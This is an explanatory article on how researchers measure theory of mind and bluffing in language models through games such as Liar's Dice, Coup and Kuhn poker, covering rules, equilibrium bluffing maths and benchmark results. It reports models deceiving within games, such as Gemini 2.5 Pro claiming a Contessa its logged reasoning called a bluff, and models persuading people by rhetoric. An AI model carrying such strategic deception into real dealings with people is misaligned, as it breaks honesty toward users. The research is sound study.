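# Theory of mind and deception in language models that play bluffing games

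## Liar's Dice, Skull and Coup, and the two skills they call for

Liar's Dice, Skull and Coup are bluffing games. Each player has hidden information, in the form of dice, discs or cards that the others cannot see, and makes claims that the others have to believe or doubt. Playing well takes two skills: working out opponents' hidden information and keeping them from working out one's own. Researchers now measure both skills in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by having them play these games.

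### The rules

In the usual form of Liar's Dice, every player rolls five dice under a cup and looks only at his own. The first player bids by naming a face and the minimum number of dice he claims are showing it, counting all the dice on the table. Each player after him must either raise the bid (more dice, or the same number of a higher face, though house rules differ) or challenge the previous one. In many versions a 1 counts as any face. After a challenge, everyone lifts the cups and counts. If at least as many dice match as the bid claimed, the challenger loses a die. Otherwise the bidder does. The last player with dice wins. In an example from the rulebook for the 25th Century Games edition, Jack bids five 3s and Morgan challenges. There are seven, so Morgan loses two dice, because this edition sets the penalty at the difference between the bid and the count.

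Skull, designed by Hervé Marly, is played with discs. Each player has four with identical backs, three with a rose on the front and one with a skull. (The 2023 rulebook from the publisher, Space Cowboys, calls the roses flowers.) Everyone lays one disc face down. In turn, players then either add a disc to their pile or open the bidding by naming how many discs they will turn over without revealing a skull. After that, players can only outbid or pass. The highest bidder must turn over the number of discs he bid, starting with all his own. If he succeeds, he wins the round, and the first player to win two rounds wins the game. If he reveals a skull, he loses a disc for good, and only he knows which. In an example from the older edition, reproduced by the retailer FGBradley's, a player who needs five roses turns over his own two, then one from each of two opponents, then reveals a skull in the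 pile of a player who has laid two. The rulebook confusingly calls the highest bidder the Challenger, whereas in Liar's Dice and Coup the challenger is the player who disputes somebody else's claim.

Coup gives each player two coins and two face-down cards from a deck with three copies each of five characters. Players take one action per turn. Any player can take one coin, take two as "foreign aid", or pay seven to make an opponent give up a card. Other actions belong to characters: the Duke takes three coins as tax, the Captain steals two from another player, the Assassin pays three to remove an opponent's card, and the Ambassador exchanges cards with the deck. Characters can also block actions. The Duke stops foreign aid, the Captain and the Ambassador stop a theft, and the Contessa stops an assassination. Players may claim any character, whether or not they have it, and anyone may challenge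 the claim. If the claimant cannot show the card, they lose one of their own. If they can, the challenger loses a card and the claimant swaps the exposed card for a new one. The last player with a card wins. Saba Imran, who had six language models play against each other, gives an example in which player 1 takes the tax, player 4 challenges, player 1 shows a Duke, and player 4 has to give up a Captain.

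Players have the same two tasks in all three games. The first is to infer what the others hold from what they do. Jack's bid suggests that he has some 3s under his cup, because he would have had less reason to name that face without them. A bid in Skull suggests that the bidder has roses on his own mat, because he will have to turn those discs over first. In Coup, a player who lets an assassination go through probably has no Contessa.

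The other task is to choose moves knowing that everyone else is making the same sort of inferences. If Jack only ever bids the face he has most of, his bids reveal which face that is. A Coup player who never claims a character he lacks is just as easy to read. Players can give less away by varying what they do, or they can mislead the others with a false claim. How often a false claim is worth making is a mathematical question.

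Some of the inference is just counting. A Coup player who holds two Dukes and sees the third face up knows that any opponent's claim to have a Duke is false, without considering what the opponent is thinking.

### Belief, deception, lie and bluff

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and intentions to others and to use them to predict or influence what they do. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) traces the term to a 1978 paper by Premack and Woodruff, who asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. A first-order belief is what I think you hold or believe, such as Morgan's estimate of how many 3s Jack has. A second-order belief is what I think you think I hold or believe, such as Jack's guess at how many 3s Morgan thinks Jack has.

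In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet play poker against one another. One copy wrote of an opponent, "He knows I'm tight so my bluffs will get through". A tight player bets only on strong cards. The writer attributed to the opponent a belief about the writer's own play, then based a plan on that belief.

Deception is acting so as to cause or maintain a false belief in someone else. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that others will believe it. A bluff is a move that represents a hand or position the player does not have. One move can be all three. In one of Imran's games, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, faced an assassination without a Contessa in its hand. Its logged reasoning described a block as a bluff and predicted that the attacker, with one card left, would be unlikely to risk a challenge. The model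 then announced that it had a Contessa, a claim that contradicted its own logged reasoning and could work only if the attacker thought it might be true.

Skull allows deception without any false statement. A tip on Board Game Arena, a website for playing board games online, is that a player who has laid a skull can bid 1. The bid commits him to turning over only one disc, but that disc would have to be his own, so the others conclude that it is a rose, and one of them may outbid him and turn over the skull. The bluff is risky because if everybody passes, the bidder must turn over his own skull. Players can even deceive with a true statement. In his afterword to the Space Cowboys rulebook, Marly dares players to warn the highest bidder truthfully that they have laid a skull and then watch him turn it over anyway.

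It is harder to call a bluff a lie in Liar's Dice. Suppose that Jack had no 3 under his cup when he bid five 3s. The bid was a bluff because it represented a hand he did not have. But it was a claim about all the dice on the table, so it would still have been true if there were seven 3s under the other cups. Jack could not have known whether it was true, so "lie" fits badly here. There is also the separate question of whether a bluff that the rules permit is a lie at all.

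Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, cite a 1983 argument by the psychologists Wimmer and Perner that deceiving someone on purpose requires understanding that others can be wrong, because the deceiver has to make another person's false belief part of a plan. Lin and Hou distinguish a simple bluff, in which a player raises on a weak hand regardless of the opponent, from a bluff that a player makes because he predicts that this particular opponent will fold. A player could make the simple kind out of habit or at random, so a count of bluffs does not measure theory of mind unless one also knows why the player made them.

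### From stories to play

Most tests of theory of mind in language models have used written stories. The standard one is the false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner devised for children. In its best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and somebody moves it to a box while she is away. The test-taker must say where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because she did not see the move. Second-order versions ask what one character believes that another believes. Strachan and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, matched adults on false-belief stories. According to *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), the leading models now often pass the short versions but still do worse than people on longer and harder ones.

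Critics doubted these scores early on. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), their main complaint was that the classic tests and their answers were common in the training data, so a model may have passed from memory. In 2023, Ullman tested for this by making small changes to familiar stories. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and a character who reads the label expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 often failed to adjust its answer.

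Memory does not explain everything, though. Keller and Eisenmann point to studies that used newly written stories. On one set, GPT-4 did better than chance but stayed about ten percentage points below people, and on another it did about as well as six-year-olds. They also report that Pi and colleagues found that many of the errors on Ullman's stories went away once the text stated what a person can see through a transparent bag, so those errors had more to do with knowledge of bags than with beliefs.

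A further objection, which would hold even if every story were new, is that the reader of a story only predicts what somebody else will do and takes no part in the events. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, point out that a reader can answer the Sally question correctly without attributing any belief to her, by using the rule of thumb that people look for things where they last saw them. They add that in ordinary life people use theory of mind mostly as participants, and often to change what someone else thinks.

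In the MindGames test, a persuader has to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by disclosing some facts and withholding others, without stating anything false. The target is a scripted program that responds only to facts bearing on its assigned preferences. When the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview (trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers) succeeded in 78% of games and people in 22%. When the persuader had to find these things out by asking, people succeeded in 29%, while o1-preview did not reliably beat the 10% that the researchers had set as chance. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a later model, o3, and found the same weakness. These results are good evidence that a player can be skilled at using known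 beliefs but poor at finding out unknown ones. A test based on a story that supplies all the relevant facts cannot distinguish these two skills.

Bluffing games answer both objections in part. The deal is random, so the model can't memorise the answers, and it has to choose a move and face the consequences. Lin and Hou make this case for poker, though they overstate it when they write that all earlier tests were static, since MindGames had appeared nine months before. But Imran concedes that models' training data includes material about Coup, so they may be repeating strategies from it, and she would like to see a newly invented game. A model may also succeed against an opponent without working out what the opponent thinks. When Moore and colleagues replaced the scripted target with human beings, o3 persuaded them better than human persuaders did, even though it had just failed to work out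 the hidden wishes of a much simpler target. Moore and colleagues attribute this to rhetoric.

### How a language model takes its turn

A language model takes in text and returns text, so another program has to run the game. That program deals the cards, enforces the rules, and describes the position in words each time the model has to make a decision. In Imran's version of Coup, the description contains a reminder of the rules, each player's coins and number of cards, the cards players have lost, a list of past moves, and the model's own hand. In the second round of one game, for example, the description lists the model as player 2, with two coins, a Contessa and a Captain, and shows that player 4 has lost a Captain after a failed challenge.

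The model replies with a function call, a structured message that names one of the permitted actions, and the program carries out that action. The message also has a field for the model's reasoning, which the program stores but never shows to any player, including the same model on later turns. This text records what the model wrote before it moved, which may not be what produced the move. In some of the games, another field lets the model speak to the other players.

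Since the program has a record of every card, it can mark each claim true or false and each challenge right or wrong without a human judge. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) contrasts this kind of scoring with WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf. WOLF took the speakers' own reports of their honesty as the truth.

Researchers can also ask a model during play what the other players hold or believe, and its answer is called an elicited belief. Having to answer may change how the model plays afterward. *Confident at the moment of action* describes MafiaScope, a tool for the game Mafia that avoids this by asking its questions on a copy of the model's text, so the answers never enter the game.

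A model of this kind retains nothing between calls except the text that the program gives it again. It can learn an opponent's habits only if that text includes a history of past moves or the model's own notes. Lin and Hou gave some of their poker players a file to write in between hands, and one noted that "Doyle folds to aggression on the turn", meaning this opponent gives up when somebody raises after the fourth shared card. Anyone can open the file and compare the note with how Doyle played.

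## How to calculate a good bluff and a good challenge

A player decides whether to challenge by estimating how likely the claim is to be true, and whether to bluff by estimating how often the other players will let the bluff pass. In a small enough game, the player can calculate both using arithmetic.

### A challenge in Liar's Dice

Suppose Jack and Morgan have five dice each, no face is wild, and whoever loses a challenge loses one die. Morgan has two 4s and Jack bids five 4s, so his bid is true if he has at least three.

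Morgan can calculate the chance that at least three of five dice show a 4 by counting outcomes. Five dice can fall in 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 7,776 ways. Exactly three dice show a 4 in 250 of them (10 choices of which three dice, times 25 combinations for the other two), exactly four in 25, and all five in 1. That makes 276 out of 7,776, or about 3.5%.

If Morgan stopped there she would challenge at once. But Jack has looked at his dice, so his bid is evidence about them, and how strong that evidence is depends on how Jack plays. Suppose Morgan thinks, from earlier rounds, that he makes this bid 80% of the time when he has three or more 4s and 5% of the time when he has fewer. Of the 7,776 possible rolls, he would then bid five 4s on about 221 with the 4s to back it up (80% of 276) and on 375 without them (5% of 7,500). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light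 of evidence, divides the true bids by all the bids:

P(true, given the bid) = (0.80 × 276) / (0.80 × 276 + 0.05 × 7,500) ≈ 37%

The bid has made three 4s about ten times as likely as before, but there is still a 63% chance that the bid is false, so Morgan should challenge.

If Jack is more cautious and makes the bid on only 1% of the rolls that don't support it, the 375 false bids shrink to 75. The probability that the bid is true rises to about 75%, so a challenge would lose about three times out of four. Morgan's dice and the bid are the same as before, but the odds have reversed because her opponent model (her estimate of how this opponent acts with each possible hand) has changed. A challenge is equally likely to win or lose when Jack bluffs on about 2.9% of the rolls that don't support his bid.

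A challenge that loses three times out of four is normally a bad one, but the rules require Morgan to raise if she doesn't challenge. A raise to six 4s would be a bluff, since Jack would need to have four of them, which happens only about 7% of the time. If we assume that she wins whenever Jack raises again, the bluff does better than the challenge as long as he raises at least about one time in five. Her choice therefore depends on how likely she thinks Jack is to challenge.

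The 80% and the 5% also depend on what Jack thinks Morgan has. If she had bid 4s earlier in the round, he might expect her to have two or three, and might bid five with only two. His bid would then be weaker evidence that he has three. To set the two percentages, Morgan therefore needs a second-order belief, which is a belief about what Jack believes about her dice.

### How often to bluff

Jack's best bluffing rate is harder to work out, because Morgan will adjust to whatever he does. The standard worked example is Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), which solves a game with only three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3.

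Morgan and Jack each pay an ante (a compulsory stake) of one unit and draw one card. Morgan acts first and can pass or bet one more unit. If both pass or both bet, the higher card wins all the money. Passing after the other player has bet is called folding, and the player who folds loses the ante. If Morgan passes and Jack then bets, she gets a second turn and can either fold or call (match his bet).

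Say that Morgan has the 2, has passed, and now faces a bet. Jack has either the 3 or the 1. With the 3 he always bets, because he can't lose. With the 1, a bet is a bluff. Folding costs Morgan one unit. Calling wins her two units if Jack is bluffing and loses her two if he isn't. If q is the share of Jack's bets that are bluffs, a call is worth on average

2q − 2(1 − q) = 4q − 2

This equals −1, the cost of folding, when q is one quarter, so at that point Morgan does equally well by calling or folding. If fewer of Jack's bets are bluffs, she should fold every time, and if more are, she should call every time. Since Jack is equally likely to have the 1 or the 3, he reaches a quarter by making one bluff for every three honest bets, so he should bet with the 1 a third of the time.

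That third is one part of Jack's equilibrium strategy, and the other is to call with the 2 a third of the time when Morgan bets. Strategies are in equilibrium when no player can gain by changing only their own. Kuhn showed that Jack, who acts second, has only this one equilibrium strategy, while Morgan has a range of them. When both play equilibrium strategies, Morgan loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand, which Kuhn attributed to her having to act first.

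Suppose that Jack never bluffs but otherwise plays as before. Morgan can now fold the 2 to every bet, because he bets only with the 3. When she has the 3, she should bet at once instead of waiting for a bluff. Kuhn's table of payoffs implies that she will then win 1/18 of a unit per hand instead of losing 1/18. If Jack bluffs every time he has the 1, she should call every bet when she has the 2, and pass with the 3 to give him a chance to bluff. That earns her 1/6 of a unit per hand. Over 100 hands, she can expect to gain 5.6 units if Jack never bluffs and 16.7 if he always bluffs with the 1, compared with a loss of 5.6 if he bluffs at his original rate.

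Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, analyze a simpler situation that shows why neither extreme works. The bettor has a card that is either certain to win or certain to lose, and only he knows which. He always bets with a winning card, and he has to choose what to do with a losing one. His opponent can only call or fold. If both kinds of card are equally likely and the bet is the same size as the ante, the bettor's average winnings per hand are:

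| Bettor's strategy | If the opponent always folds | If the opponent always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 0 | 1/2 |
| Always bluffs | 1 | 0 |
| Bluffs with a third of his losing cards | 1/3 | 1/3 |

An opponent who knows that the bettor never bluffs will fold, and one who knows that he always bluffs will call. Either way, the bettor wins nothing on average. By bluffing with a third of his losing cards, he wins an average of a third of a unit per hand whatever the opponent does.

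The bettor is using a mixed strategy, which chooses between moves at random with fixed probabilities. A player who bluffed with exactly every third losing card would bluff at the right frequency, but an opponent who noticed the pattern could call every bluff. Language models often fail to randomize. In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, Yang (2025) found that the weaker of the five models he tested played predictably even when the instructions stated that random play was the equilibrium.

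How often to bluff depends on the size of the bet relative to the ante. According to the formula in Ferguson and Ferguson's paper, for an ante of a and a bet of b, bluffs should make up b / (2a + 2b) of all bets, unless winning cards are so common that the opponent should always fold. The share is a quarter when the bet equals the ante and a third when it equals the whole pot. Calling a larger bet costs more relative to what the caller can win, so a larger share of the bets can be bluffs.

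In Kuhn's game, by contrast, neither player bluffs at equilibrium when the bet is twice the ante. A bluff with the 1 gains two antes if the opponent folds and loses one bet, the same amount, if she calls. She has the 3 half the time and always calls with it, so the bluff succeeds at most half the time and at best breaks even. The right amount of bluffing in one game is therefore a poor guide to the right amount in another.

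### Computing an equilibrium for a full game

Kuhn could solve his game by hand because it is tiny. For larger games, researchers often use counterfactual regret minimization, a method in which a program plays against itself and corrects its strategy after each round. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) explains the idea with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose you play rock, the opponent plays paper, and you lose a dollar. Your regret for a move is how much better you would have done by playing it, which is one dollar for paper (a draw) and two for scissors (a win). In the next round you choose each move with a probability proportional to its total regret, so 0 for rock, 1/3 for paper and 2/3 for scissors. Suppose you then play scissors and lose to rock. Rock would have been one dollar better and paper two, so the total regrets are now 1 for rock,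 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, and the probabilities become 1/6, 3/6 and 2/6.

In a game with several turns, the program keeps these totals for every situation a player can distinguish by his own hand and the moves so far. It weights each regret by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring the game to that situation if the player were trying to reach it. "Counterfactual" refers to this assumption about the player. The strategy can change sharply from one round to the next. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, the average strategy over all the rounds approaches an equilibrium. Neller and Lanctot warn that people often mistakenly expect this of the final strategy.

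Kuhn's game has 12 such situations, while two-player Dudo, a form of Liar's Dice, has more than 290 quintillion when each side starts with five dice. *Approximating Optimal Dudo Play with Fixed-Strategy Iteration Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Hnath, 2012) cut this to fewer than 22 million by having the program store only part of the bidding. Training was still too slow, because the number of times the program returned to the same situation grew exponentially with the length of the game. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement from the Dudo work in which a single training pass, for one pair of rolls with seven dice in all, took about four and a half days. Neller and Hnath solved this by holding the strategies fixed during each pass, so that the program could reuse its results. They were the first to compute a close approximation to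 an equilibrium for the full two-player game.

An equilibrium strategy gives researchers a standard for judging bids in two-player Liar's Dice, at least under the rules that Neller and Hnath used. The standard doesn't carry over to six-player games. An equilibrium strategy for two players guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent, but with three or more players there is no such guarantee if several of the others don't play the equilibrium. The equilibrium is also much harder to compute with more players.

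### Playing the equilibrium or playing the opponent

A player who follows an equilibrium strategy doesn't need to know anything about her opponent. Morgan can fold and call at Kuhn's frequencies against a stranger, and in the long run she will lose no more than 1/18 of a unit per hand. She still infers what Jack might have from his bet, but she can take the probabilities from the equilibrium instead of from his past play.

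The drawback is that an equilibrium player also ignores the opponent's mistakes. In the table above, the equilibrium bettor wins a third of a unit per hand from an opponent who always folds, but could win a whole unit by bluffing every time. To take that extra money, a player has to notice that this opponent folds too much. In Kuhn's game, Morgan can come out ahead only by exploiting such habits.

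*Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) measured how long it takes to learn an opponent's habits in Kuhn's game. A program acted first in each hand against six opponents with fixed strategies. It had to estimate only how often each opponent bluffed with the lowest card and called with the middle one. After a period of exploring, it switched to the strategy that would win the most if its estimates were correct. It needed about 200 hands to come close to the maximum possible winnings against a typical opponent, and several hundred against most of the others. Another method, which tried out ready-made strategies and favored those that had won the most, had not reached that level after 900 hands.

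Those numbers are discouraging for larger games, where there is far more to learn about an opponent. But the program could profit from an imperfect estimate, and switching after about 50 hands worked well against all six opponents. A wrong starting assumption did little harm when it had the weight of two imaginary observations, but made the results much worse when it had the weight of twenty.

Exploiting an opponent is also risky, because the exploiter has to leave the safe strategy. Suppose Morgan decides that Jack never bluffs, so she folds every 2 to a bet and always bets at once with the 3. If Jack notices, he can bluff with every 1 and fold every 2 when she bets. Under Kuhn's payoffs, she then loses an average of a third of a unit per hand, six times her loss at equilibrium. Hoehn and colleagues avoided this danger by keeping their opponents' strategies fixed, but real opponents have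 no reason to keep theirs fixed.

The case for modeling opponents is stronger in games with more players, where equilibrium play offers less protection. Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022) built a program that learned from its opponents' play in a three-player version of Kuhn's game. In tests, it significantly outperformed a wide variety of opponents, including exact equilibrium strategies.

A high score in a bluffing game can therefore come from either kind of play. Only a player who exploits opponents has to estimate how a particular opponent plays, and even that estimate may be just a tally of the opponent's past moves.

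### What each measure captures

Researchers most often report the win rate. It is easy to understand, but it depends on the opponents and ignores how much each win was worth. In Kuhn's game, for example, one of Morgan's equilibrium strategies is to bet every 3, bet a third of her 1s, and call with two thirds of her 2s. If Jack also plays his equilibrium strategy, she wins about 52% of the hands but still loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand, because her average loss is larger than her average win. GTBench, a set of ten games that includes Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice, scores games of this type only by wins, losses and draws. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GTBENCH*, calculate the score as a player's points minus the opponent's, divided by the total, so 30 wins and 20 losses give 0.2. Morgan would have a positive score even though she loses units on average.

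Payoff, the amount won or lost, corrects this in games with stakes of different sizes. But payoff still depends on the opponents, and a few large pots can determine the total. In Coup and the usual form of Liar's Dice, players don't win or lose money, so the only result is who is left at the end.

Bluff frequency describes a player's style, but it doesn't measure skill unless somebody has worked out how often the player should bluff in that situation. It is also easy to misread, because two studies can calculate it differently and report different figures for identical play. For example, when Jack follows Kuhn's strategy after a pass, he bluffs 33% of the time when he has the 1, but only 25% of his bets are bluffs when Morgan has the 2.

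Bluff success rate, usually the share of bluffs that go unchallenged, seems closer to a measure of skill, but a high rate isn't always good. When Jack bets with the 1 instead of passing, he gains two units if Morgan folds and loses one extra unit if she calls, so he breaks even if one bluff in three succeeds. A player with a success rate of 90% may have timid opponents, or he may be bluffing only when he is almost sure to get away with it and missing many profitable chances.

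Challenge accuracy, the share of challenges that turn out to be right, has the same weakness. Morgan made the correct decision when she challenged the bid of five 4s, which had a 37% chance of being true, but 37 in 100 such challenges would fail. In Kuhn's game, a player who calls with the 2 breaks even if she is right only a quarter of the time, because she risks one more unit to win the three already on the table. A player can also raise her challenge accuracy by challenging only absurd claims, and the measure doesn't count the false claims she lets pass.

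Exploitability is how much a strategy loses to an opponent who knows it and plays the best response. For Jack, it is 1/18 of a unit per hand if he never bluffs and 1/6 if he always does. Unlike the other measures of results, it doesn't depend on which opponents a player happened to face. But it measures only the worst case, so it doesn't reflect how good a player is at finding other people's mistakes. It also takes a lot of computation to measure in larger games. Dewey and colleagues trained a program called Solly to play Liar's Poker, a relative of Liar's Dice played with hands of digits. To estimate Solly's exploitability, they trained new programs, over a million steps each, to beat a frozen copy of it. They treat the result as a lower bound, since a better opponent might have found weaknesses that theirs missed. Running the same test on a language model would require the model to make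 moves on a similar scale.

None of these measures shows what a player thinks the others have, so researchers have to ask. Suppose Morgan says that Jack's bid has a 37% chance of being true. Lifting the cups once can't prove her right or wrong, but researchers can collect many such answers and check whether about 37% of the bids she rated that way were true. This shows whether her estimates are accurate, but not whether she used them to choose her move.

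### How much luck can hide

Luck with dice and cards makes a win rate from a short series of games unreliable. The standard error measures how far a result typically strays from the true figure by chance. For a win rate p over n independent games, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. A player whose true win rate is 50% has a standard error of 7.1 percentage points after 50 games, 5 points after 100, and 1.6 points after 1,000. About 95% of results fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so this player's measured win rate will usually be between 36% and 64% after 50 games, 40% and 60% after 100, and 47% and 53% after 1,000.

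A player with a true win rate of 55% would need about 400 games before their lead over 50% was twice the standard error. Duan and colleagues ran 50 matches per pairing in GTBench, with each side going first in 25. Alternating who goes first removes the advantage of position but does little to reduce the effect of luck in the deal. Yang's ten tournaments per pair give a standard error of about 16 percentage points in the win rate.

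At a table of six equally good players, each can expect to win about 17% of the games. Over 50 games, the standard error of that rate is 5.3 points, so a player who wins 25% is only about one and a half standard errors above it.

Payoffs vary as well. When Solly played 100 hands against two expert human players at a time, it won 54% of them and gained an average of 0.17 units per hand. The standard error was 0.15, so Dewey and colleagues couldn't rule out an average of zero.

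Figures for bluffs and challenges usually come from even less data, because a player may bluff only once in several games. If 100 games contain 20 bluffs, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The true uncertainty may be larger, because this calculation assumes that the bluffs are independent, and several may come from the same game, against an opponent who has just seen the player caught.

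## Liar's Dice: what helps a language model play better

GTBench, a 2024 set of ten games, includes about the smallest possible version of Liar's Dice, with two players and one die each. The instructions give the model the rules, its own die, the opponent's last bid and a list of legal moves. They leave out all earlier bids and games, so the model can learn almost nothing about an opponent's habits.

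Duan and colleagues tested models of that time, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, against two programs. One chose moves at random. The other used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many continuations from the current position and favors the moves that most often lead to wins. The models scored close to −1 against the search program at Liar's Dice, which means they lost nearly every game.

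This was an exception to the study's main finding. The models lost almost every match at games with no chance or hidden information, such as Connect Four, but did about as well as the search program at most of the others. Duan and colleagues attribute the exception to two-player Liar's Dice having so little randomness that it is close to a game of complete information. This is hard to accept, because a hidden die can show any of six faces, while the opponent's card in Kuhn poker is one of only two, and GPT-4 did better than the same program at Kuhn poker. The models may simply have played Liar's Dice very badly, for example by raising when they should have challenged. The program's simulations may also have used the real value of the hidden die. Duan and colleagues describe the simulations as starting from the current state of the game, which leaves unclear whether that state included the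 die's value.

Matches between models gave a clearer ranking. Duan and colleagues used Elo ratings, the chess system in which a win earns more points against a stronger opponent. Every model started at 1,500. At Liar's Dice, Llama 3 finished on 1,695, GPT-4 on 1,677, GPT-3.5 on 1,459 and the small Mistral 7B on 1,310. Under the Elo formula, GPT-4 should beat GPT-3.5 about 78% of the time and Llama 3 slightly less than half the time.

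Asking a model to write out its thoughts before moving did not reliably help. Averaged over the ten games, GPT-4 scored 0.13 against GPT-3.5 with or without this instruction, while the score of CodeLlama, a model trained on computer code, fell from −0.01 to −0.09 when the instruction was added. When Duan and colleagues read 157 of GPT-4's turns in various games, the most common fault was a sensible plan followed by a move that didn't carry it out. These models are several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

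### Training by self-play

One way to improve a model is to train it on its own games. Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*. They used Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and six of the GTBench games, including Liar's Dice and Kuhn poker. The model played 1,000 games against a copy of itself. For each move in each position, a program calculated how often the player who made it went on to win. Moves that won more than half the time counted as good. The researchers trained the model first to imitate the good moves, and then to prefer them to the bad ones.

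The trained model won 54.76% of its games against GPT-4 Turbo, counting each draw as half a win. Self-play worked better than training against weaker or stronger opponents. The untrained model won only about 5% of its games against the strongest search program, so it had few good moves to learn from.

But the 54.76% is an average over six games, four of which have no hidden information, so it is weak evidence about bluffing. The method also suits bluffing games poorly. When Jack has the 1 in Kuhn's game, for example, a bluff can be the right move even if it usually fails, but the half-the-time standard would count it as bad. The standard also can't express a mixed strategy.

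Self-play on a bluffing game can improve skills unrelated to reasoning about opponents. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained another small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on Kuhn poker alone. Its average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 43.4%. They found signs that the model had carried over habits such as calculating expected values and working through cases one by one. A model may therefore improve at bluffing games by getting better at calculation, without getting better at judging what other players believe.

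### Three kinds of help

In *SAGE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) tried to separate the kinds of help a model can use. They used DeepSeek v4 flash with thinking mode turned off, so the results don't show how a reasoning model would play. In their version of Liar's Dice, each player has two three-sided dice, a 1 counts as any face, and whoever loses a challenge gives up one die.

The model faced six opponents. Two were ordinary programs, one playing at random and one following an equilibrium strategy. The other four were language models with instructions to play a part:

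- The Bluffer makes its bids sound stronger than its dice.
- The Honest player bids only what its own dice support, and challenges when it has no honest raise.
- The Aggressive Challenger is quick to dispute a bid.
- The Conservative Challenger prefers to keep the bidding going.

Each version of the model played 30 games in each seat against each opponent, or 360 games in all.

The full system, SAGE, adds three things to the plain model's instructions. The first is an equilibrium policy, which the researchers computed in advance with a form of counterfactual regret minimization, stopping once its average exploitability was below 0.01 points per game. On each turn, a program looks up the position and gives the model the recommended probability of each move. The model must start from these probabilities but may depart from them.

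SAGE also gives the model an estimate of the opponent's style. After each game, a program measures behavior such as how often the opponent challenged, how high it bid and how fast it raised. It compares these figures with typical ones for the six styles and reports a probability for each, such as 88.7% for Random and 5.9% for Bluffer. The language model only decides how to use this estimate.

The last addition comes from earlier games in the same series. SAGE finds up to three similar positions and has the model write down possibilities it may have overlooked in them. In one game, the model wrote that an opponent's low opening bid might be bait for a raise that the opponent would then challenge.

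### A position from the prompts

Much of this game is counting, as one position in the published prompts shows. The model has a 1 and a 3. It opened with a bid of one 3, and the opponent raised to two 3s. The model can challenge, bid three 2s or bid three 3s.

Since the 1 is wild, the model's own dice already make two 3s. The opponent's bid is true, and a challenge is certain to lose. A bid of three 3s is true if at least one of the opponent's two dice shows a 1 or a 3. Each die has a one-in-three chance of showing a 2 instead, so before taking the opponent's bid into account,

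P(at least three 3s) = 1 − (1/3 × 1/3) = 8/9

A bid of three 2s is true only if both of the opponent's dice show a 1 or a 2, which has a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

The opponent's style affects how much its bid adds to these figures. The Honest player would bid two 3s only if both of its dice counted as 3s, so there would be four 3s on the table. If the model then bid three 3s, the Honest player couldn't support a higher bid with its two dice, so it would have to challenge and would lose. A random player's bid reveals almost nothing, so the probability stays near 8/9. Three 3s looks like the best bid against both opponents, and finding it requires no theory of mind.

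Strangely, the equilibrium policy in the prompt gives three 3s a probability of only 45%. It gives 37% to three 2s and 18% to the challenge that is certain to lose. That challenge always loses one die, which is the most a raise can lose. Chen and colleagues don't comment on this. The numbers may only illustrate the format. They may also reflect a real flaw, because an equilibrium strategy only has to be right in positions that come up when both players follow it, and an approximate one can play badly in positions that rarely do. In other examples from the study, the policy usually opens with two 3s when the player's own dice guarantee that bid, so a position that began with one 3 may have been rare in training.

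### Results

The plain model won 60.8% of its games, and SAGE won 74.7%. The study describes the same difference as a 127.6% improvement in average payoff, from 0.217 to 0.494 units per game, which makes it sound larger.

Chen and colleagues tested the equilibrium policy and the opponent estimate alone, then removed each addition from the full system in turn. They report how much payoff was lost with each removal. A win is worth one unit and a loss is worth minus one, so we halved the lost payoff to calculate the three drops in win rate in the table.

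| Help given to the model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 60.8% |
| Opponent estimate | 60.0% |
| Equilibrium policy | 69.8% |
| Opponent estimate and past positions | 63.6% (calculated) |
| Equilibrium policy and opponent estimate | 70.8% (calculated) |
| Equilibrium policy and past positions | 71.7% (calculated) |
| All three (SAGE) | 74.7% |

Adding the equilibrium policy raised the win rate by 9 to 11 percentage points in every version the researchers added it to. Adding the opponent estimate changed the win rate by −0.8 points on its own, +1.0 when the model already had the equilibrium policy, and +3.0 when it had the policy and the past positions. With 360 games per version, the standard error of a difference between two win rates is about 3.5 points, so all three results for the opponent estimate are compatible with either no effect or a modest one.

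The estimate led the model to write more about the opponent, from about 120 tokens (word fragments) per game in the plain version to 2,800, but the model won three fewer games.

The language model's own reasoning may contribute little to the gain from the equilibrium policy. A program that played the policy without a language model won 68.3% of its games, about the same as the model that had the policy in its instructions. SAGE won 23 more games than this program, a lead of 6.4 percentage points, or almost two standard errors. This is the best sign in these results that the model can do more than copy the policy, but it doesn't show whether the extra wins came from reading opponents.

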